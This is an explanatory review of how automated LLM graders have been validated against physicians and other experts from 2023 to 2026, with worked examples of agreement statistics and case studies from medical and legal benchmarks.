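# How automated graders have compared with physicians, scientists and other experts, 2023–2026

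## How an automated grader is checked against experts

An automated grader is a language model that marks another AI system's output. Many papers call it an "LLM judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Researchers use one when no program can check the answer, as with advice to a patient, a legal opinion, a mathematical proof or an attempt to replicate a published study. The grader usually gets the task, the output and a rubric, a list of requirements that often carry different numbers of points. It either marks each requirement, or criterion, as met or not met, or gives the whole answer one score. The usual reason to trust its marks is a validation, in which experts mark a sample of the same outputs and researchers compare the two sets of marks.

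Cost is the main reason not to leave all the grading to experts. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of real work from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) timed the professionals who judged the models' deliverables. A review took 109 minutes on average and cost about $86 at the median wage of each occupation. The true cost was probably higher, since the reviewers were unusually experienced. The team collected nine expert comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 comparisons per model. At the average figures, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost $170,000, and most of that expense would recur with each new model. This estimate is rough, because the 109 minutes cover only an expert's first look at a task and later looks are presumably faster.

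In medicine, too, expert annotation is slow and expensive enough to limit both the size of datasets and the pace of evaluation, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE cost little, but they count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, so an answer that gives the wrong dose can still score well.

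### The steps of a validation

Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) wanted an automated grader for long written solutions to exam cases in *BenGER*, a benchmark of German law. They checked the grader in roughly the order that most validations follow.

The check began with a sample of 45 solutions, three for each of 15 cases. One was by a person working without AI, one by a person working with it, and one by an AI system. The sample limits what the result can support because only 15 of the solutions came from an AI system working alone, and the grader went on to mark close to 7,000 AI-written solutions to other exams.

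Each solution in the sample then went to three expert reviewers, who did not know its origin and used the same ten-part rubric as the grader. The shared rubric matters because low agreement might otherwise only mean that the experts and the model had different instructions. The person who wrote each case also reviewed its solutions, but Nagl and colleagues excluded those reviews from the agreement figures because that person knew the intended answer.

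The grader then marked the same 45 solutions. Ideally, it uses the same model version and prompt as in real use, because validating one configuration provides little evidence about another. Language models can give different marks on different runs, so the team ran the grader three times. The team also tried five other models in its place.

Researchers compare the automated grader's marks with a reference label, the expert mark that counts as correct. The label can come from one expert, the majority of several, or a discussion in which the experts settle their differences (adjudication). The researchers then compute an agreement statistic and compare it with expert–expert agreement, how often two experts give the same mark. In GDPval, for instance, the automated grader agreed with experts on 66% of comparisons, and the experts agreed with each other on 71%. The most obvious problem with using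 expert–expert agreement as the standard is that the standard is low when experts often disagree.

This last comparison is fair only if the grader and the individual experts are compared with the same standard, whether that is a single expert or a majority of experts. Suppose three experts each mark a criterion correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors. Any two of them will agree on 74.5% of the criteria. Their majority will be right on about 94%, and a grader that is also 85% accurate will match that majority on about 81%. The grader can therefore seem to beat the experts by six points when it is only as accurate as one of them.

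Leaving out the experts' own score is worse. Omar, Dror and colleagues point out in *AltRA-Test* (2026) that individual humans also depart from the majority label, so even a human would score less than perfectly against it, by an amount that depends on the task. Without the experts' score, a reader cannot tell whether an accuracy of 80% is good or poor.

### The statistics

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same mark:

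$$p_o = \frac{\text{items with the same mark}}{\text{all items}}$$

Percent agreement is simple to understand but easily inflated. If the experts mark 77 of 100 criteria as met and 23 as not met, and the grader matches them on 70 of the met and 12 of the not met, agreement is 82%. A grader that marked every criterion as met would still reach 77%.

| | Grader: met | Grader: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
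| Experts: met | 70 | 7 | 77 |
| Experts: not met | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

Raw agreement is 82%. But a grader that marked every criterion met, without reading anything, would reach 77%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It starts from the agreement that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each mark, and measures how much of the remaining distance they cover:

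$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here the experts use "met" 77% of the time and the grader 81%, so chance agreement is

$$p_e = 0.77 \times 0.81 + 0.23 \times 0.19 \approx 0.667$$

and kappa is (0.82 − 0.667) / (1 − 0.667), or about 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The grader that always marks "met" gets exactly 0, since its expected agreement by chance is also 77%.

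Macro F1 takes another route to the same worry. For each mark $c$ it compares the number of items on which both sides used that mark with the number of times each side used it:

$$F_1(c) = \frac{2 \times \text{items that both marked } c}{\text{experts' uses of } c + \text{grader's uses of } c}$$

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each mark, so the rarer mark counts as much as the common one. In the example, F1 is 140/158, or 0.89, for "met" and 24/42, or 0.57, for "not met", which gives a macro F1 of 0.73. The grader that always marks "met" scores 0.87 on "met" and 0 on "not met", for a macro F1 of about 0.44.

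Neither correction shows the direction of the errors. The grader in the example was lenient, meaning that it tended to pass criteria that the experts failed (11 of 23). A stricter grader that matched the experts on 60 of the met criteria and 22 of the not met would also have a raw agreement of 82%, but it would pass only one criterion that the experts failed.

| Grader | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Macro F1 |
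|---|---|---|---|
| Matches 70 met, 12 not met | 82% | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Marks everything met | 77% | 0 | 0.44 |
| Matches 60 met, 22 not met | 82% | 0.59 | 0.79 |

Kappa also depends on how often each mark is used. If the experts and the grader each marked half of the criteria "met", the same 82% agreement would give a kappa of 0.64. Graders that err at similar rates can therefore have different kappas in studies with different shares of met criteria, so it helps to know those shares before ranking the graders. Cohen's kappa compares two graders at a time. For larger panels, researchers use related measures such as Fleiss's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, and alpha can also be calculated when some marks are missing.

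Scores on a scale require other statistics. A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's r measures how closely they follow a straight line, while Spearman's rho compares only their rank orders. Both run from −1 to 1, and neither is affected by a constant difference in level. If experts give four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8 points out of ten and the grader gives them 4, 6, 8 and 10, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though every score is two points too high. The extra points don't matter if the aim is to rank systems, but if the pass mark is six, the grader passes the second answer, which the experts failed.

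The intraclass correlation, or ICC, can reveal the difference. It is the share of variation in the scores that comes from the items rather than from the graders. In the version that counts differences of level, the four answers above contribute a variance of about 6.7 and the gap between the graders contributes 2, so the ICC is 6.7/8.7, or 0.77. The consistency version ignores the gap and gives 1. If a paper reports an ICC without naming the version, readers can't tell whether it counts differences of level.

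In the healthcare studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, the statistic mostly depends on the form of the mark. Researchers commonly use kappa or ICC for categories and ordered ratings, a correlation for continuous scores, and F1 and related measures for classification. BenGER reports a Pearson correlation of 0.76 and a kappa of 0.60 for one grader on one set of solutions. The two statistics measure different things, and neither can be converted into the other.

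### The 2023 starting point

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) set out to study the approach systematically for the first time, and their result became the standard of comparison for later work. Six chatbots answered 80 two-part questions on subjects from creative writing to mathematics. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 also judged each pair, with the answers shown in both orders, and the team recorded a tie if its verdict changed with the order.

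The main finding of Zheng and colleagues was that GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time, the same level as between people. On the first part of the questions, agreement was 85% between GPT-4 and a human and 81% between two humans. Both figures exclude ties, which removes over a third of the comparisons (859 of 1,343 remained for GPT-4 and humans). With ties included, agreement falls to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random voting. GPT-4's agreement with humans is slightly higher than agreement between humans either way. The comparison is fair in the sense set out above, since the study paired individuals with individuals throughout.

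It is unclear how far this agreement carries over to expert work. The paper counts its labelers as experts because graduate students are more skilled than average crowd workers, but they judged randomly assigned questions, not ones matched to their fields. They recorded which of two chat replies they preferred. Much of the agreement also came from easy pairs. It was 70% when the two chatbots were close in quality and nearly 100% when they were far apart. On mathematics, where a reply can be simply wrong, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials in the same study. That fell to 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand on its own.

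When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the team showed them GPT-4's reasoning. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The experiment can't show whether GPT-4 had noticed something they had missed or was just persuasive. In later validations, experts therefore have to finish marking before they see the grader's marks, or part of the agreement will come from the grader's influence on them.

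### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a statistical test for deciding whether a grader is good enough, which comparing two percentages doesn't settle. The test needs at least three human annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out each expert in turn and treats the others as the standard. For every item it measures what share of the remaining experts gave the same mark as the model, and what share gave the same mark as the expert left out. Write $\rho_j^f$ for the proportion of items on which the model matches the rest at least as well as expert $j$ does, and $\rho_j^h$ for the proportion on which expert $j$ does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both. The model wins against expert $j$ if a one-sided t-test rejects the hypothesis

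$$\rho_j^f \le \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

after a correction for running several tests at once. It passes if it wins against at least half of the experts, which with three experts means two.

The term $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that lets a model pass even if it does somewhat worse than the person it replaces, because the model's marks are far cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest setting it to 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.

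With three experts and met-or-not-met marks, an item is a tie if the two remaining experts disagree, because any mark then matches exactly one of them, or if the model and the left-out expert give the same mark. The comparison therefore depends only on items where the remaining two agree and the model and the left-out expert differ. Suppose that, out of 100 criteria, there are 8 such items where the model matches the pair and 15 where the left-out expert does. Then $\rho_j^f$ is 0.85 and $\rho_j^h$ is 0.92, so the expert is ahead by 0.07. The model wins with a tolerance of 0.2 (t is about −2.7) but not with a tolerance of 0.1 (t is about −0.6).

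A pass means that the grader is worse than an expert by no more than a margin the researcher chose, not that it marks as well as one. The suggested margin is widest where the annotators are experts, which makes sense as advice on spending but makes a pass weaker evidence of accuracy. The choice of margin can decide the result. Across the ten datasets in the paper, nearly every model passed with a margin above 0.3 and nearly every one failed with a margin below 0.05. Calderon and colleagues say that researchers should justify their margin, taking into account the consequences of a wrong mark, and should set it to zero if they want to claim that a model outperforms people.

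Even at 0.2, the test was harder to pass than the 2023 comparison might suggest. One of the ten datasets came from MT-Bench, the question set of Zheng and colleagues, and had three experts and 120 comparisons. GPT-4o matched the majority label on 68% of the comparisons, and the experts agreed with each other on 66%, but GPT-4o won against none of the three experts. MT-Bench was the only dataset on which no model passed with any style of prompt. A failed test may only mean too little data, so this doesn't prove that the models judged worse than the experts. Each comparison also had just two experts on average, so "the rest" was often one person. The result does show that two similar percentages establish little on a sample of this size.

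The test can also mislead when one mark is much more common than the others. In a dataset of machine-written summaries, the experts gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. A small model, Mistral, passed on that aspect because it also gave the top score most of the time, much like a grader that marks everything as met. Yet its scores over the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rarer marks more weight and advise testing each aspect separately.

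The test is hard to use in many projects because it compares the model with named individuals, each of whom should have marked at least 30 items, while these projects spread the items over a large pool of people. Omar and colleagues, including all three creators of the original test, built a successor for such projects. It repeatedly draws a panel of human marks for each item, usually three, replaces one with the model's mark, and checks how far the panel's internal agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) falls. The largest drop allowed is a tenth of the humans' own disagreement, so the mixed panel has to stay above 0.56 if three people reach an alpha of 0.6, and above 0.89 if they reach 0.9.

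This test is stricter where people agree well. On one set of image captions, human agreement was 0.87, the best mixed panel reached 0.85, and every model failed. Across 20 datasets, when the models reasoned step by step before answering, they passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset. They passed in 95 when each used its best style of prompt. One image dataset had independently known answers, which allowed a check on the test. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, 8 passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Where people barely agree, the margin is so wide that random marks began to pass in simulations once human agreement (alpha) fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend running the test only where alpha is at least 0.2.

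Nagl and colleagues applied the original test to their German case solutions. Two graders from different companies passed the test on the human-written solutions.

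## Medical rubrics marked one criterion at a time

HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations that OpenAI released in May 2025, grades each reply on many separate criteria. Physicians read a conversation ending with a user's message and write the criteria for the reply, each worth between −10 and 10 points, with positive scores for what a good reply contains and negative scores for errors. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: a reply earns 7 points if it states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to produce 5,000 conversations.

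The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, receives the conversation, the reply and a single criterion, then writes a short explanation and marks the criterion as met or not met. Each criterion goes in a separate request, without the grader's other marks for the same reply. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) reprints the instructions, which include rules for some common ambiguities. A criterion with several parts is met only if the reply satisfies all of them, but examples after "such as" are optional. For a negative criterion, "met" means that the reply contains the error.

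A program then adds up the points. If criterion $i$ carries $p_i$ points, and $m_i$ is 1 when the grader marks it met and 0 otherwise, the score for one conversation is

$$\text{case score} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, m_i}{\sum_i \max(p_i, 0)}$$

The denominator is the highest score a reply could earn. A model's overall score is the average of its case scores, limited to the range 0 to 1.

If a rubric has three criteria, worth 7, 5 and −8 points, a reply that meets only the first scores 7/12, or 0.58. If the grader wrongly marks the penalty as met too, the score drops by 0.67, to −1/12. The same mistake on the 5-point criterion would raise the score by 0.42. Raw agreement, kappa and macro F1 do not reflect this difference because they count every criterion equally.

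### HealthBench's check against physicians

OpenAI also published the physicians' marks that it used to check the grader. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed them in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* to find out why physicians disagree. They counted 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply marked on one criterion. Most cases had two physicians, and none had more than five. GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' marks. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between the model and physicians and between physicians themselves.

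The percentages in that range are more likely macro F1 scores for different groups of criteria than raw agreement rates, because physicians were unanimous in 77.5% of the cases, which is above the top of the range.

Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. In the previous section's worked example, which had the same share, a grader that marked everything as met had a macro F1 of 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored far higher. But two physicians marking the same case disagreed about 22% of the time. Because only 23% of the marks were "not met", this means that when one physician marked a criterion as not met, the other did the same only about half the time.

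Agnoli and colleagues, who wanted to use the grader to audit the AI summaries in Google's search results, repeated OpenAI's calculation on a random sample of 3,000 cases with 6,200 physician marks. GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.707 against the physicians, who reached 0.681 against each other. The comparison is fair because both were measured against individual physicians. The result confirms OpenAI's figure but isn't independent evidence, because it uses the same physician marks.

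Hisada and colleagues found the opposite in a smaller check, running graders in English on 52 HealthBench conversations, with 412 cases and 852 physician marks. The graders reached 0.667 to 0.674, while the physicians reached 0.728 against each other. The sample is small, and the conversations came from a selection of consultations with patients and other lay users, so this result doesn't overturn the larger one. Still, the physicians' figure differs by 0.047 between the two samples, which is more than GPT-4.1's lead of 0.026 in the larger sample. HealthBench's marks support the claim that the grader agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, but only weakly support the claim that it agrees better.

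All of these results concern only 34 of HealthBench's criteria, the "consensus criteria" that physicians wrote for use across many conversations. The benchmark has 48,562 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), and most apply to a single conversation.

Comparing 34 with 48,562 somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the shared criteria recur. In the audit by Agnoli and colleagues, GPT-4.1 marked 3,474 search summaries on 41,180 criteria, of which 6,152 (15%) were shared. The other 85% had no physician marks to check the grader against. Among criteria about accuracy and completeness, the summaries met 91% of the shared ones but only 43% of those written for the question. A slightly too generous grader does little harm on the shared criteria, where nearly everything passes anyway, but can do much more on the question-specific ones.

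Criteria for a single conversation might be easier to mark, since it is usually clear whether a reply names a particular drug, or harder, since they can require specialist knowledge. HealthBench's validation can't show which. Later benchmarks applied the same measure to criteria for individual cases. *LiveMedBench* (2026), for instance, compared its grader with two physicians on 50 cases, using each case's own criteria. The Chinese and Japanese benchmarks below did this on a larger scale or in more detail.

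### ClinConsensus and a grader tuned on physicians' marks

ClinConsensus is a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 clinical cases from a team at Alibaba. Each case has 30 equally weighted criteria, none with negative points. About 42% of the 75,000 criterion entries appear in only one case.

Two separate groups of physicians marked models' answers to 250 of the cases. The first had 90 members, 80 of them residents (doctors still in specialist training). The second had 45 physicians, who were more senior. Each group marked 5,750 answers, each on 30 criteria. Both groups marked answers from the same 11 models, an overlap of 2,750 answers and 82,500 criteria.

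Across those 11 models, macro F1 between the two groups averaged 0.772, ranging from 0.706 for answers by Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for those by DeepSeek V3.2. The physicians tended to disagree about answers that were generally sensible but incomplete. For example, one patient with diabetes reported dizziness, chest tightness on exertion and nearly fainting. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the warning signs but gave mostly general advice, while the rubric required specifics such as when to seek emergency care. Whether the general advice was enough depended on how the physicians read the criterion, and the two groups often read it differently, with a macro F1 of 0.253 on that answer.

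Zheng, Li and colleagues then tested three graders on the same 82,500 criteria: GPT-5.1 with a strict prompt, the small open model Qwen3-8B as released, and a version of Qwen3-8B they had tuned on physicians' marks.

| Grader | Macro F1 against group 1 (mostly residents) | Macro F1 against group 2 (more senior) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 0.782 | 0.771 | 0.777 |
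| Qwen3-8B, tuned | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.826 |

GPT-5.1 scored slightly below the physicians' 0.772, and the untuned Qwen3-8B was about level with it. Surprisingly, the small model did at least as well as GPT-5.1, which is far more capable in general. The most likely reason is that GPT-5.1 was stricter than the physicians. It marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the first group of physicians marked 51.0% and the second 54.3%. GPT-5.1 must therefore have disagreed with the first group on at least 14% of the criteria and with the second on at least 17%, however good its medical knowledge.

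Tuning can close this kind of gap. The team trained Qwen3-8B to reproduce 52,209 marks that physicians had given to answers from 12 other models. This gave the model thousands of examples of how strictly physicians apply criteria, such as how explicit advice has to be before it counts, though it probably taught the model little medicine. On the full benchmark, the tuned grader marked criteria as "met" more often than GPT-5.1 did, by an average of 8.7 percentage points.

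The tuned grader also agreed with the physicians more closely than they agreed with each other (0.826 versus 0.772). A grader can do this without having better judgment than a physician, because a model trained on many physicians' marks learns the typical mark and drops much of the individual variation. A second physician's marks still include that physician's own errors.

A more serious caveat is that the test set held out the 11 models whose answers the grader marked, but not the cases. The tuned grader was therefore probably trained on physicians' marks for other answers to the same 250 cases, on many of the same criteria. The score of 0.826 is good evidence that it can mark answers from a new model, but much weaker evidence that it would do as well on the other 2,250 cases.

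Despite these results the team uses GPT-5.1 as its main grader, for two reasons. It had no training on the benchmark's physician marks, and its strictness makes the reported scores conservative. The cost of that choice is larger than it looks because of how ClinConsensus computes scores. An answer that meets fewer than 10 of the 30 criteria scores zero, and one that meets $s \ge 10$ scores

$$\frac{s - 9}{21}$$

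The threshold of 10 comes from physicians' own answers to 285 cases, which met an average of 10.19 criteria when other physicians marked them. The benchmark applies this threshold to marks from GPT-5.1, which is stricter than physicians. At the rates above, physicians would credit the average answer with 15 or 16 criteria, while GPT-5.1 would credit it with about 11. An answer credited with 15 criteria scores 29%, compared with 10% for one credited with 11.

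Rankings differ less between graders. GPT-5.1 and the tuned grader ordered the 11 models similarly by number of criteria marked as met (Spearman's rho of 0.79), and two of the top three models were the same. GPT-5.2 came first under both, so its lead did not depend on having a grader from its own developer.

### Nine candidate graders in Japan

JHealthBench-L (November 2026) consists of 79 HealthBench consultations and 1,022 criteria that Japanese physicians adapted to their health system, including its drugs, guidelines and emergency numbers. Its validation is smaller than the Chinese one but more useful for choosing a grader, because Hisada and colleagues compared nine grader configurations and wrote down their selection rule beforehand.

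For each case, two physicians independently marked one existing AI reply on every criterion. They agreed on 75.6% of the 911 criteria that both saw with the same wording (kappa 0.51, macro F1 0.756). Physician members then led the research team in settling the disagreements, which produced 997 reference labels over 77 cases.

Each candidate marked all 997 items. In the table, "thinking" means that the model reasons at length before it answers. The case-score error is the average absolute difference between the scores computed from the grader's marks and those computed from the reference labels. The bias shows whether the grader's scores were too low or too high on average.

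| Grader | Macro F1 | Kappa | Case-score error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no thinking | 0.851 | 0.70 | 0.144 | −0.046 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | 0.70 | 0.187 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | 0.847 | 0.70 | 0.197 | −0.130 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low thinking | 0.846 | 0.69 | 0.184 | −0.141 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, medium thinking | 0.825 | 0.65 | 0.180 | −0.080 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no thinking | 0.824 | 0.65 | 0.226 | −0.192 |
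| Qwen3.8-27B, low thinking | 0.820 | 0.64 | 0.189 | −0.109 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low thinking | 0.820 | 0.65 | 0.216 | −0.192 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 | 0.59 | 0.261 | −0.219 |
| One physician against the other | 0.756 | 0.51 | 0.235 | |

The rule for choosing a grader was roughly as follows. The best candidate is the one with the highest macro F1. Another candidate counts as "not inferior" if the 95% confidence interval of its difference in macro F1 from the best stays above −0.03. Among those that qualify, the team prefers a model it can run on its own computers, then the cheapest commercial one. The rule excludes graders that often return unusable output or change more than a tenth of their marks between runs.

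Qwen3.8-27B without thinking had the highest macro F1 and runs locally, so the team made it the main grader. Claude Opus 5.5 and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash were not inferior to it. The team chose Gemini with low thinking as the second grader because it cost $0.00084 per mark, about a seventh of the price of Opus. More thinking lowered the macro F1 of Qwen3.8-27B by about 0.03 and made almost no difference for the other two models tested at more than one setting.

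A grader can have a higher macro F1 than another and still make larger errors in its case scores. GPT-6.1-Sol beat the physicians on macro F1, at 0.795 to 0.756, but its case-score error was larger, at 0.261 to 0.235. Opus nearly equalled Qwen on macro F1 but had a clearly larger error in case scores. Some mistakes cancel out in the sum of points when they go in both directions, but they add up when a grader is consistently too strict. All nine candidates were too strict, as GPT-5.1 was in China, and GPT-6.1-Sol's average score was 0.22 too low. For a benchmark that reports scores between 0 and 1, error in case scores should matter at least as much as macro F1.

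All nine graders also exceeded the physicians' macro F1 of 0.756, but that comparison is unfair because only the graders were scored against settled labels. Against the same labels, the two physicians reached 0.858 and 0.898, both higher than the best grader. This comparison favours the physicians, however, because their own marks went into the labels. The label repeats their mark wherever they agreed on an unchanged criterion, which was about three quarters of the time.

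A rough estimate avoids both problems. If two equally accurate physicians make independent errors and agree on 75.6% of the items, each is right about 86% of the time. The labels are split almost evenly between met (48%) and not met, so accuracy and macro F1 should be close. On this estimate, the best grader, at 0.851, is about as good as one physician, and the weakest is clearly worse.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a fairer way to score the physicians, because their own marks don't contribute to the standard they have to meet. Three chief physicians mark the answers to 159 items, and each is compared only with the other two. A fourth physician decides where those two disagree. The rule for accepting the grader is lenient, however. The grader passes if its macro F1 is no lower than the bottom quartile of the reviewers' figures,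 or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. The second condition is easier to meet with less data, because a smaller sample gives a wider interval.

The Japanese figures also show why macro F1 should not be compared across benchmarks. The two physicians in Japan agreed on 75.6% of the criteria and HealthBench's physicians on about 78%, yet macro F1 was 0.756 in Japan and only 0.681 for the HealthBench physicians. Like kappa, macro F1 depends on how often each mark occurs, and "not met" is rare in HealthBench. A grader that scores 0.71 on HealthBench is therefore not necessarily worse than one that scores 0.80 on JHealthBench-L.

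With that reservation, the Chinese and Japanese studies give no sign that criteria written for individual cases are much harder for a language model to mark than HealthBench's 34 shared ones, a question HealthBench left open. On criteria that were mostly case-specific, graders agreed with physicians almost as closely as physicians agreed with each other, or more closely.

### HealthBench Professional

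In April 2026 OpenAI published HealthBench Professional, which applies the same format to questions from clinicians. It has 525 conversations and 1,135 physician-written criteria, so a typical rubric has only two or three criteria and each mark counts for more. *InclusionMed* (2026) includes the benchmark in a larger collection of medical tests and reports a score adjusted for reply length, since length can influence automated grading.

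Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, had several models mark replies on this benchmark. The models agreed with one another more closely (kappas of 0.74 to 0.88) than graders agreed with reference labels in Japan (0.59 to 0.70) or the Japanese physicians agreed with each other (0.51). But the study had no marks from clinicians, and agreement between models can't replace them. The nine candidate models in the Japanese study came from four developers, yet all marked too strictly, so a second model may well repeat the first one's mistakes.

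Dixit and Hosseini mainly examine the rubrics themselves. Many criteria in HealthBench Professional combine several requirements, using "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". Suppose a 6-point criterion requires at least one of three pieces of advice. A reply with one of them earns all 6 points. If the criterion is split into three worth 2 points each, the same reply earns 2.

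The two researchers made this change throughout the benchmark and had the same graders re-mark the same replies. For replies by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores in the conversations that had them by 8.4 percentage points when the model graded itself and by 15.9 points when GPT-5.4 was the grader. Splitting the "all of" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points in the conversations that had them, because replies could now earn partial credit. With both kinds split, six models lost between 0.6 and 2.9 points over the whole benchmark and stayed in the same order. These results show that absolute scores depend on choices in the rubric that comparing marks would not detect. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that the results do not show the original wording was wrong, because a physician may have meant that one piece of advice is enough.

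Some criteria are mistaken. When Hisada and colleagues adapted the original HealthBench cases, over a third of the problems they corrected came from the source rubrics. One rubric gave 7 points for suggesting that a patient might split or skip a dose of her antidepressant, but took away 10 for recommending such a change without consulting her psychiatrist. Another took 8 points from any reply that told a caller to follow the emergency dispatcher's instructions. A physician and an automated grader would both correctly mark that last criterion as met, so they would agree even though the reply lost points for good advice.

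## Clinical answers and notes scored as a whole

HealthBench's grader judges one criterion at a time, not the overall quality of a reply. In other medical studies, the grader must weigh strengths against weaknesses to give a score, such as 3 out of 5 for how well a note is organised or 14 out of 19 for a diagnostic argument. That score can differ from a physician's by a little or a lot.

Researchers can therefore report how often the grader gives the same score as the physicians, how far apart their scores usually are, or whether the grader ranks the answers in the same order. These measures can give very different results. Suppose physicians score six notes 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4 out of 5. One grader scores every note one point higher than the physicians did, and another gives every note a 4.

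| Grader | Exact match | Within one point | Average distance | Correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one point too high | 0% | 100% | 1.0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Gives every note a 4 | 50% | 67% | 1.0 | undefined | 0 |

Both graders are off by one point on average. The generous one never gives the same score as the physicians but ranks the outputs correctly, while the other matches half of the physicians' scores without reading the outputs. The second grader looks even better when most outputs are good and the physicians' scores cluster near the top of the scale.

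The last column is quadratic-weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for ordered scores that penalises large differences more than small ones:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference on the same answer}}{\text{average squared difference if the scores were paired at random}}$$

Unlike a correlation, weighted kappa drops when a grader is consistently too generous or too strict.

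### Correlation with physicians on intake notes

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Individual*, used correlation to compare GPT-4o-mini's scores with those of licensed physicians. They had built Aegle, a group of AI agents that interviews a patient and writes the first clinical note. GPT-4o-mini scored the notes for clinical reasoning, readability and how well they followed the standard format of a medical note. The physicians used the same rubrics to score 150 notes. DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-Max had each written up the same 50 cases from ClinicalBench, a collection of Chinese hospital records.

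GPT-4o-mini generally gave higher scores to the notes that physicians scored higher. The correlation between their scores (Pearson's r) ranged from 0.664 for readability to 0.862 for clinical reasoning. The range was similar (0.625 to 0.840) in a second set of 150 notes, on patients with abdominal pain.

These values are correlations, so they don't show whether the scores were too high or too low overall. The paper also doesn't report how closely physicians agreed with each other, so it is hard to tell whether 0.664 is poor or about as good as a second physician would manage.

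Some of the correlation probably comes from differences between the three models. On ClinicalBench as a whole, the grader, GPT-4o-mini, gave average clinical reasoning scores of about 41 to GPT-4o, 51 to DeepSeek-V3.2 and 62 to Qwen3-Max, with a standard deviation of 9 to 10 within each model. Differences between models therefore account for about 45% of the variation in its scores. If the same were true of the physicians' scores, r would be about 0.45 even if the physicians and the grader agreed only on which model wrote better notes. An overall r of 0.862 would then correspond to an r of about 0.75 among notes by a single model.

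Chen and colleagues wanted to rank systems, and for that purpose the overall level of the grader's scores matters little as long as the grader treats every system alike. But the physicians scored none of Aegle's notes. Aegle led the next-best system on clinical reasoning by 4.4 points (72.8 to 68.4), and a slight bias toward Aegle's writing style could produce that gap without affecting any of the reported correlations.

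### Summaries of patient records

*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured both consistency and distance on a task that many hospitals now give to language models. Before an appointment, a model summarises the notes from a patient's last three to five visits for the doctor. The notes for one patient typically ran to about 3,000 words.

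The physicians and the grader both used PDSQI-9, an instrument that the same group had developed for this purpose. According to *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), existing instruments were often unsuitable for text written by language models and had not been validated on real records. The older instrument on which PDSQI-9 is based, for instance, could not capture invented facts. With PDSQI-9, raters use five-point scales to score how well cited, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct and synthesised a summary is. They also answer yes or no to whether it contains stigmatising language.

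Seven physicians scored 200 summaries, though not every physician scored every one. Croxford and colleagues used 160 of the summaries to develop their graders and the other 40 to test them. Each grader received the notes, the summary, the rubric and the specialty of the doctor who would read the summary. The team ran each grader seven times and compared its median scores with the physicians' medians. The table shows most of the graders. A positive difference means the grader gave higher scores than the physicians.

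| Grader | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha | Median difference (middle half of differences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, five examples in the prompt | 0.818 | 0.677 | 0 (0 to 1) |
| o3-mini, no examples | 0.803 | 0.665 | 0 (0 to 1) |
| Three o3-mini agents in discussion | 0.768 | 0.623 | 0 (−1 to 1) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.762 | 0.613 | 0 (0 to 1) |
| Mixtral 8×22B, tuned | 0.746 | 0.459 | 1 (0 to 1) |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 0.733 | 0.429 | 1 (0 to 1) |
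| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.730 | 0.574 | 0 (0 to 1) |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 0.698 | 0.532 | 0 (−1 to 1) |
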